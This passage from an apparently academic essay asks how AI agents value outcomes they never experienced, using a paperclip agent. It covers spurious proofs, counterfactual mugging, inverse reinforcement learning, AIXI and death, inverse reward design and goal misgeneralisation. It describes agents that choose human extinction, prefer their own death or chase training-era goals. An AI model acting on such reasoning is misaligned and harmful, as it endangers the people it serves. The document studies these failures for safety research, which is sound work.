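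The answer can depend on which mistakes we imagine. In Ann and Bob's second game, let *r* be the probability that Ann, having gone on once by mistake, would wrongly stop at her last move. Bob gets 3(1 − *r*) on average by going on and 1 by stopping, so he should stop if *r* is above two thirds. If Ann's slips are independent and rare, *r* is close to zero, but it could be close to one if they come from a lasting fault. Making the first slip less probable doesn't help Bob determine which kind it would be.

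A second repair treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. In a conditional probability system, the agent has a probability function for every possible supposition A, each of which gives A itself a probability of 1. A multiplication rule connects them. If C can happen only when B does, and B only when A does, then:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A).

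Let A be everything the agent thinks possible, B be "the agent expands" and C be "the agent expands and nobody remains". An agent that is certain not to expand can still believe that expansion would kill everyone with a probability of 95%, because 0 = 0.95 × 0. A probability of 10% would be just as consistent, because 0 = 0.1 × 0. The system allows the agent to have an opinion about the expansion but doesn't determine what that opinion should be.

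The third repair ranks several probability distributions. The first describes what the agent expects, the second describes what it would expect if the first turned out to be wrong, and so on, until every possible event has a positive probability in at least one distribution. The agent compares plans by their expected utility under the first distribution and uses the second only to break a tie. In the entry game, the incumbent's first distribution has the newcomer staying out, so fighting and accommodating both yield 2. Its second has the newcomer entering, so the incumbent chooses accommodating, which yields 1, over fighting, which yields −1. Entry is no longer a null event, because it can affect a choice between plans that would otherwise be equal.

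But the second distribution can only break ties left by the first. Suppose a factory has a safety valve, and the agent is sure that nobody will ever need it. Under the second distribution, removing the valve kills everyone in the building. Under the first, it frees enough steel for one more clip. An agent that ranks its distributions would remove the valve, whereas one that kept even a small positive probability of needing it could weigh the deaths against the steel. It therefore seems safer for an agent not to be certain that a dangerous situation will never arise.

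Someone still has to supply the numbers, and a causal model is one way to do so. An intervention sets a variable to a value, so the calculation never divides by the probability of that value. An agent can therefore assess an act it is sure not to perform, provided it can treat its own choice as a variable that something outside the model could set.

### The five and the ten

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider agents for which that proviso fails. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its decision is also a fact about that world. If it knows its own program well enough, it may be able to prove what it will do, and supposing that it does anything else then contradicts what it knows.

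Their example could hardly be simpler. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its universe, which simply pays out whatever it takes. It decides as follows:

1. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
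2. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five.
3. If it finds none in the time available, it takes the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, although we would expect it to take the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the five. The first half of P is then true, because taking the five gives 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in elementary logic any conditional with a false antecedent is true. So if P is provable, P is true.

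The agent can go through this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, we can prove the statement. So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the five, even if it thinks for longer. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because of an absurd claim about what it would get by taking it, and the claim is true only because the agent rejects the ten.

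An agent choosing between our two plans could make the same mistake. It might want clips to be used, which favours the modest plan, and still expand because it had proved that the modest plan would lead to no clips being used. The proof would contain no error, and nothing that happened after the expansion would contradict it.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent above takes the ten only by default, so one repair is to have it look for any proof about the two options, shortest first, and act on what it finds. That works in this universe, where it is very easy to prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. But in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

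We might instead make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since its hardware could always fail. This removes the division by zero, but the resulting conditional probabilities may be unreasonable. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the left-hand path because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would run into other trouble. The right-hand path itself may be safe. The same objection applies to judging the dangers of expansion by what a faulty machine would do. Doubt about the situation doesn't always help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof when it reasons about the case where it does.

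A more promising repair is to make the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one yields. With enough similar choices, it should discover that taking the ten yields 10. However, an act can have different results as a rare accident than as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her program. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire somebody who steals as a rule. The method would also be unacceptable for teaching a paperclip agent about human extinction, because the agent would have to cause it.

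Game theorists sometimes avoid the problem by assumption. Bonanno assumes that a player who is still deliberating has beliefs about what would follow each available act, but none about which act she will choose. This seems to describe people fairly well, since they rarely predict their own decisions while making them. The assumption is harder to apply to a program that can inspect its own code. In the standard Bayesian setting, agents know every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own program also knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that the difficulty remains even if agents don't know every logical truth.

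In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant regarded the problem as unsolved. People offered a five-dollar bill or a ten can think "I'd have to be blind to take the five" and still take the ten, but nobody could yet write down how they do it. This seems to be a real gap in the theory. Demski and Garrabrant were not predicting that intelligent machines would leave the ten, and the example alone gives no reason to expect that of systems that don't choose by searching for proofs.

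### Paying for a coin that fell the other way

An agent can also be certain that a situation won't arise because the chance for it has passed. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* presents a puzzle of this kind. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

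Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails would have been worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing would have been worth nothing. If you had known about the game, you could have signed a contract to pay, with a penalty of $1,000 for backing out. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. By then, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, and you are certain that heads will not happen.

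Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. An agent that follows it does whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, even after learning how things turned out. Demski and Garrabrant offer an equivalent problem with no mysterious being. A player receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. An opponent then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the player loses *p*² dollars. A player with a low card loses nothing if she shows it. But if she would always show a low card, an opponent who understands her will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever it is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, the opponent says one half, and she always loses 25 cents. She therefore does better on average by hiding her card, even though she loses 25 cents when it is low that she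 could have kept by showing it.

Readers in the *counterfactual mugging* discussion gave several reasons for refusing. The simplest is that the outcome is already known. One of them wrote of the chances of heads and tails, "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree." Others said that rational people act on new information, and that committing to pay before a toss differs from paying after it. Someone who would refuse on tails would miss the $10,000 if the coin came up heads, and would then wish they had been the sort of person who pays. But that isn't obviously a reason to pay $100 once the coin has come up tails.

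Defenders of paying have a variant in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 on either outcome, and someone who always refuses gets nothing, so refusing is the worse policy for certain, not just on average. But once the coin has landed, paying doesn't affect whether you receive the $10,000, so a determined refuser can still refuse here too.

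Another objection is that a different being might reward refusal. Suppose Nomega gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega, and you will meet Nomega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. The usual reply is that in Nesov's story you have met Omega, not Nomega. That answers the objection if we judge policies by what you know now, but you also know that the coin came up tails. To recommend paying, we have to use what you know about Omega and ignore what you know about the coin.

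The stakes also matter. One reader had Omega ask for fifteen murders instead of $100, and another had it ask for the destruction of our region of the universe. An agent that cares about people could get a similar offer, in which Omega would have created a trillion happy lives on heads if the agent would carry out the expansion on tails. By the same arithmetic, the agent should expand for the sake of people who will never exist. The agent might reply that it is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega, but others in the discussion called that a dodge, because the question was what to do if you are sane.

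Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether to choose by the $4,950 the policy was worth before the toss or the $100 the act loses afterwards. The entry game raises the same question. If the newcomer can read the incumbent's program, a policy of fighting is worth 2 and a policy of accommodating is worth 1. But if the newcomer ever came in by mistake, fighting would leave the incumbent 2 worse off than accommodating. Selten's test evaluates the act after the newcomer has entered, whereas an updateless agent would evaluate the policy and fight.

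Demski and Garrabrant point out that the updateless approach also has a practical limit. An earlier self can choose a good policy only for situations it can foresee, and a realistic agent will keep meeting possibilities it never thought of. One participant in the discussion found an exception even for an agent that accepts the theory. If its makers defined its probabilities and utilities only for worlds where the coin comes up tails, the $10,000 has no value to it, because its goals don't cover the world where it would have been paid.

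## What values do learning systems give to states outside their training?

Most of the agents we have considered so far had their values written down in advance, but a learning system usually gets its values from watching what people do or from a score it earns as it acts. Both sources cover only the situations that come up in training, and a world without people isn't one of them. If the system ever has to compare plans that could lead to such a world, it will still give that world some value.

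### What behaviour leaves open

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximize the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour that we assume is good and works out what the reward might be. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards that would make a given policy optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

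The lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition. If the reward depends only on the current state, a policy is optimal exactly when its action in each state leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, chosen action) × V(*s*′) ≥ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, other action) × V(*s*′).

Here V(*s*′) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s*′ onwards if it follows the policy.

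Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each day while people exist, and each day's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Staying among people is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Each morning the agent could instead expand and live permanently in an empty world, where it would receive *e* a day, worth 10*e* in total. If we watch it for years and it never expands, we can infer only that *e* is at most 1, so *e* could be 0.99 or minus a million.

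The difference would matter if the agent had to consider a plan with a 1% chance of emptying the world. If *e* is 0.99, an empty world lowers the agent's value by 0.1, so the risk lowers the plan's expected value by 0.001, and almost any benefit would justify the plan. If *e* is minus a million, the risk lowers the expected value by about 100,000.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, since every policy is then as good as any other. To choose between the candidates, researchers add a second objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another set of slides with the same title, mentions maximum margin methods, which look for the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the most. In our example, such a method would give the empty world the lowest reward the programmer allows, so the strength of the agent's apparent aversion to that world would come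 from the programmer's limit.

### Predictions that survive an arbitrary zero

Economists who infer firms' payoffs from their decisions have closely studied which payoffs the data leave undetermined. Their models include some randomness in each decision, so the frequency of a choice shows how much better it is than the alternative. Suppose a paperclip factory opens on 73% of days. In the logit, a standard model, this means opening is worth 1 unit more than staying shut. The data determine this difference but not the payoff of either choice.

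We can now predict how often the factory would open if we added 1 to the payoff from opening, or if we doubled that payoff:

| Payoffs that fit the data | Open now | After adding 1 | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut 0, open 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Shut 2, open 3 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Shut −3, open −2 | 73% | 88% | 27% |

The prediction about adding 1 is the same in every row, but the prediction about doubling depends on where we put the zero and reverses in the last row.

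Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which predictions can still be made when today's choice also affects tomorrow's situation. With *A* actions and *X* states, there are *AX* payoffs to find but only (*A* − 1)*X* independent choice frequencies, so *X* payoffs remain free. Researchers usually fix these with a normalisation, such as setting one action's payoff to zero in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the same method for learned rewards, and an alternative that makes the rewards in each state add up to zero.

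Predictions don't depend on the normalisation if we add a known amount to a payoff, or if we remove an action and no states disappear with it. They generally do depend on it if we change payoffs proportionally or give one group of agents the payoffs of another. Predictions also generally fail if we change where actions lead, which is the case that matters for the expansion plan.

To see why, choose any number *h*(*x*) for each state *x*. Add it to the payoff of every action in that state, then subtract the discounted average of *h* in the states that the action leads to:

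new payoff = old payoff + *h*(*x*) − β × E[*h*(next state) | *x*, action],

where β is the discount factor. Whatever the agent does, the amount we subtract today cancels on average with the amount we add tomorrow. The best choices therefore stay the same, and no record of behaviour can tell us what *h* is. But if actions start leading somewhere else, the amounts no longer cancel. Suppose building a second factory has never hurt anyone, and we want to know whether the firm would still build if doing so would probably kill everybody. The answer depends on *h* for the empty world, which we were free to choose.

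Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much this can matter in a simulated market that firms enter and leave. If the researcher sets the firms' fixed costs to zero, their profits look high, so the estimated entry costs and resale values must also be high to explain why firms don't enter more often. The model then overstates the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs. If the researcher sets the resale value to zero instead, entry costs look low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may be in the wrong direction.

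The same problem appeared in data on American farmland. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. Adding resale prices, which show what owners expect the land to earn, showed that the data were inconsistent with that assumption. The models with and without the assumption predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, but their predictions for a fertiliser tax differed, even in direction. Resale prices helped because they measure the value of a state directly. No one buys or sells worlds without people, so an observer of the paperclip agent couldn't collect such data.

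Two further results make the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recalls a 2002 finding that, without restrictions on payoffs, choices alone can't separate payoffs from the discount factor. An agent that refuses to expand may dislike the empty world, or it may care little about later profits. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that when several agents respond to each other, even the effect of adding a known amount to a payoff can no longer be predicted safely. When one firm changes its behaviour, it alters its rivals' situation, much as a change in where their actions lead would.

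Gao's *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) gives a general test, which is that we can determine a quantity from a model only if it is the same for every set of unknowns the model treats as equivalent. Market shares normally pass, while levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare normally fail. Gao compares such percentages to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. Saying that an agent considers an empty world "twice as bad" as an office without paperclips would have the same defect unless something had fixed the zero point of the agent's scale.

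### Actions the agent doesn't take

An agent that learns from its own rewards has an advantage over somebody watching it, because it sees the numbers. But it sees them only for what it does. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the formula for Q-learning, a basic method that keeps an estimate Q for every action in every state. After taking action *A* in state *S*, receiving reward *R* and arriving in state *S*′, the agent revises one estimate:

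Q_new(*S*, *A*) = Q_old(*S*, *A*) + α × [*R* + γ × max Q(*S*′, *a*) − Q_old(*S*, *A*)].

The learning rate α controls the size of the revision, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a* available in the new state.

Suppose the estimates for the modest plan and the expansion both start at 0, and the agent happens to try the modest plan first and gets a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and ignore future rewards. With repeated tries, the estimate for the modest plan rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never expand, so its estimate for the expansion will stay at 0. The programmer set that 0 before training, so it isn't a judgement about a world without people. If she had set it to 5, the agent would have expanded on the first day.

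The usual remedy is occasional random exploration, which we have already ruled out for human extinction. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, warns more generally of traps from which an agent can't recover. An agent can learn the value of its own policy without exploring, but that value includes only the consequences of what it does. Some methods, including Q-learning, can estimate the value of a policy the agent isn't following, but they still need data on the actions that policy would take.

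Modern systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, which estimates a value for any state, including states never visited in training. The network extrapolates the values of unvisited states from visited ones that look similar, and nothing in training corrects those values if they are wrong.

Aronowitz adds that some of an agent's values lie in how it divides up the possibilities before it assigns numbers to them. Her example is Masha, who has left the religion she was raised in but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" instead of "spicy or not?". A factory agent whose states record only the number of clips can't value clips differently depending on whether there are readers. It didn't need that distinction in training because there were always readers.

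We can at least find out what reward a learned function assigns to paths the agent didn't take. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that pairs a stretch of behaviour with an alternative from the same starting point and shows the reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and would have earned 2 for swerving, a user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The paper tests the method on a simulated rescue from a burning building, with a second neural network in place of a human user. The explanations helped this network predict the rewards of unfamiliar paths, though not perfectly. But the method favours alternatives that a trained agent would be likely to choose, so it seems unlikely to select one that involves human extinction unless somebody requests it.

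### When the end scores zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an unvisited situation gets its value from a mathematical convention. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it no longer observes or acts.

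A dead agent collects no further rewards, so the formula gives death a value of zero. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if dying meant entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can receive 0.6 a day while it lives will therefore avoid death, because 0.6 is better than 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the agent receives −0.4 a day while it lives, so it prefers to die. Such a shift normally makes no difference because it affects all options equally, but here the value of death stays at 0. In general, an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 treats its end as the worst possible outcome, and one with rewards between −1 and 0 treats it as the best.

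They suggest that designers might exploit this by building an agent that would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could threaten people. They admit that a suicidal agent would bring its own risks.

The paperclip machine outlives us, so its end and ours are different events. But a programmer could easily create the same effect by stopping each training run when the last simulated person dies. The agent receives no rewards or penalties after that, so extinction has a value of zero. If the agent earns 1 for each clip it delivers, it has a reason to keep people alive and the run going. If it loses 1 for each unmet request, extinction ends its losses. The earlier goal of minimising unmet requests also favoured killing everyone, but its designer had chosen how to score the empty world, whereas this programmer may not realise that she has scored it.

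An agent like AIXI also becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, even if the danger is real, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death each day. If the environment is dangerous, the chance of surviving ten days is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so after surviving that long the agent lowers its probability of danger from 50% to 26%. But it gains this confidence only by running the risk. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about whether the jump would kill it, and may go on believing that it would.

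In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let a universal AI agent have almost any utility function over its history, not only a sum of rewards. The designer must then decide how to value histories that stop. One option is to assign them utilities directly, so an early end could be worth −5 or 5 instead of 0. The other is to treat the probability not assigned to any continuation as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then considers every way of assigning that probability and assumes the worst.

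In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky one has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, which is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, the smallest reward in the example. The risky policy then guarantees 1 in total and adds another 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, making it worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

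Assuming the worst therefore makes this agent bolder. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the two interpretations would give the same result. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

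A designer who never thought about a world without people may still have given the agent a reward formula that applies there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat such a formula as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally, and account for her having chosen it with the training environment in mind.

The agent starts with a range of rewards that the designer might really care about. For each one, it asks how likely she would have been to write the formula she did. It assumes that she tends to write formulas that produce good behaviour in training:

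P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by an agent that follows the stated one).

Here β measures how reliably she picks a good formula (it is not the discount factor), and the probabilities of all the formulas she could have written add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the agent then has

P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true).

In the paper's main example, a designer trains a robot on terrain with grass and dirt paths but forgets about lava. Her reward formula would have worked well in training whatever she thinks of lava, so the robot can't infer her view of lava from it. The robot therefore plans cautiously and goes around the lava, for instance by choosing the route with the best worst-case score across the reward formulas she might plausibly have intended.

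Suppose the stated reward for our agent is 1 per clip, and the designer might care about either all clips or only clips in use. People used every clip in training, so the formula supports both possibilities equally. If the agent initially gave them equal probability, it still does. As before, the modest plan scores 1 million in either case, while the expansion scores 10 million if all clips count and 0.5 million if only clips in use count.

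Uncertainty alone doesn't protect anyone here, because an agent that maximises expected reward will still expand. The expansion scores (10 + 0.5)/2 = 5.25 million on average, and the agent would choose it even if it saw only a 6% chance that unused clips count. The cautious agent chooses the modest plan because it compares the worst cases, which are 1 million for the modest plan and 0.5 million for the expansion.

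The worst case depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. Subtracting 20 million from every outcome under the "clips" candidate doesn't change how the plans rank under it, but the worst cases become −19 million for the modest plan and −10 million for the expansion, so the agent now expands. To prevent this, the designer has to give the candidates a common reference point, for example by scoring the result of training as zero under each one.

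The method also needs a candidate that distinguishes used clips from unused ones, which an agent won't have if it never records whether anyone is using its clips. The method's caution can also rule out good options. A robot that avoids lava because its designer never mentioned it may also avoid a new bridge. Missing some good options seems acceptable when a step is irreversible, as the expansion is.

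### Inferring unseen values from known ones

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a less cautious remedy. He points out that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is sure that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He hasn't seen the cousin react to scorpions. He infers the preference from other things the cousin probably values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx thinks a machine could similarly predict how we would value outcomes that have never occurred, where statistics about past choices can't help.

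In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ:

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

In the simple version, the impact on *x* compares what we would expect with *o* and without it:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + V(not *x*)P(not *x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x* | not *o*) + V(not *x*)P(not *x* | not *o*)].

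De Font-Reaulx recommends replacing these conditional probabilities with interventions and counterfactuals, so that the formula measures what *o* would cause rather than what it would indicate.

Let *o* be "there is a clip on this report" and *x* be "a reader finds the pages in order". Suppose *x* is worth 10 and its absence 0, and a clip raises the probability of *x* from 0.4 to 0.9. The clip's impact is 9 − 4 = 5. If the clip has no intrinsic value, it is worth 5 in total. With no readers, the probability of *x* is zero with or without the clip, so the impact is zero and the clip is worth nothing. An agent that knew why we want clips could work this out without having seen a world without humans.

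The answer depends on choosing the right *x*. If *x* were "the pages stay together", the clip would still be worth 5 with nobody alive, because pages stay together whether or not anyone reads them. The agent would also have to work out why we want the pages together. If it then added the value of the pages staying together to the value of a reader finding them in order, it would count one benefit twice.

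The formula is less useful for final goals. A paperclip maximiser might give each clip an intrinsic value of 1 and no value for its effects, so V(*o*) would be 1 in any world. But we couldn't infer that 1 from anything else the maximiser values. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's remark that an ultimate end "is never referred to any other object". If we keep asking somebody why they exercise, the answers eventually stop at the avoidance of pain, so we have to learn values of that kind some other way.

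As we saw with clips shipped and clips in use, behaviour around people can't show whether an agent values something for its own sake or for its effects. De Font-Reaulx warns that a program using inverse reinforcement learning may see someone get a flu shot and wrongly infer that the shot is rewarding in itself. To avoid this, he would rely on prior knowledge of what people generally want and believe. That seems reasonable for humans, whose reasons for wanting paperclips are familiar, but riskier for a machine whose goals may be nothing like ours.

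He has a stronger case when he claims that machines should easily infer our attitude to large catastrophes. Extinction would destroy nearly everything people are known to care about, so an agent could be wrong about many of our values and still conclude that we would hate it. Our view of leftover paperclips depends on a single small value, so an error about that value would change the agent's conclusion.

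### What trained agents have done

Experiments in 2022 showed agents pursuing the wrong goal in new situations even though the reward in training was correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and the training levels had many chests but few keys. When the researchers supplied many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

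Shah and colleagues reported a similar case in the same year. Their agents earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. The training runs were short, so monsters were nearly always present. In longer runs, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

The surplus keys and shields resemble paperclips with no paper to hold. In each case the agent kept pursuing something that had been useful throughout its training but no longer was. As Ng and Russell's result suggests, we can't tell from this behaviour whether the agent wanted keys for their own sake or had only picked up a habit. The agents were small networks, each trained on one game, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in more capable systems.

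### Asking language models

With a language model, we can describe an outcome that has never occurred and ask about it. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models many pairs of hypothetical outcomes, asked which they preferred, and looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and their ratings of gambles were closer to the expected utility of the possible results. Such a test could include "ten million paperclips exist and no humans do". But a model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't report indifference, so some of the measured preferences may come from the format of the question.

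Mazeika and colleagues also compared these utilities with the models' answers to open-ended questions. The largest models chose the outcome with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time, so the utilities and answers were related but often differed. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. The choices often failed to match the stated values. In both studies the models only gave written answers, so neither shows what a model would do if it were running a factory. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

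In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a model directly about the paperclip case. They had a language model recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn them into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People labelled 264 of the answers, to 51 of the questions, as acceptable or not. The machines' decisions in the original works agreed with these judgements 21.2% of the time. A Gemini model agreed 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when its prompt included a "constitution", a list of rules the researchers generated from other works in the collection. When the prompt was designed to provoke bad behaviour, agreement fell to 23.3% without a constitution but was 92.3% with one.

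In the paperclip question, an AI that people built to optimise paperclip production asks what to do, given that it could redirect all human resources and convert all atoms, including those in humans, into paperclips. The human judges and the Gemini model with a constitution both rejected the two answers that put production above everything else and accepted the other five, such as halting to ask its makers for clarification or finding methods that don't harm anyone.

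This is reassuring about the choice between the modest plan and the expansion, at least for written answers. But the people in the question are still alive, and each of the five acceptable answers protects them, consults them or appeals to ethical principles. The question doesn't test what the model would do if the people were already gone.

Another question in the benchmark comes closer to that. It puts the model in the position of WALL-E, the film robot that has spent centuries compacting waste alone on a deserted Earth and now finds a green sprout in a boot. The judges and the model accepted only the answer in which the robot looks after the sprout and continues its duties. They rejected the answers in which it crushes the sprout or considers cultivating life as a new directive. None of the four answers has the robot ask whether compacting the waste still has any point.

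## Would a highly intelligent agent see that the paperclips had become pointless?

Suppose the paperclip machine, alone with its 10 million clips, did ask whether its work still had a point. It could easily work out that people made clips to hold paper together, that nobody is left who wants any paper held, and that almost everyone who used to live there would have thought the clips a waste of steel. These are all facts about people, and a machine clever enough to have taken over the planet presumably knows a lot about people. But a historian can explain why the Egyptians mummified cats without wanting to do the same, and the machine could likewise know all these facts and still want to make more clips.

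"Seeing that the clips are pointless" can mean knowing that humans would find them pointless, or no longer caring about them. Philosophers disagree about whether an intelligent enough agent with that knowledge would stop caring about the clips.

### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom thinks a highly intelligent agent need not see the paperclips as pointless. His orthogonality thesis states that intelligence and final goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Exceptions include very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and intelligent agents that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

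Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no discovery about paperclips could stop the machine by itself. But the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, because the machine might have a stronger desire for clips, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who understood them, since the machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

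This last reply relies on a narrow definition of "intelligence" that excludes whatever would make the machine care about people. That definition is reasonable for Bostrom's purpose of predicting what a powerful planner would do, but it doesn't show that a planner could become so powerful without the things it excludes.

The thesis also doesn't imply that most such agents would be dangerous. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, assumes the thesis is true but disputes the next step, that agents with almost any goal would have reason to seize vast resources. He argues that this doesn't follow on either of the main philosophical accounts of what it is to promote a goal. His argument matters less for the paperclip maximiser, which could obviously use the world's steel to make paperclips.

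### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument for catastrophe from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

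A chess program can beat any human and remain harmless because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its need for electricity and people's ability to cut it off. But people who think beyond a game can also ask what it is for. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. They ask why a machine that can think of seizing the power supply wouldn't also ask whether its task is worth doing.

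Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a hugely improved program for the board game Go. On the view they criticise, the program can have four thoughts: that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that dominating the world would help, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. It supposedly can't have ten others, such as that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery. They find the line between the two groups arbitrary.

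### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, though he is unsure how often it would. He doubts that reflection would change the goal, because the machine would have to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser would therefore choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it has now.

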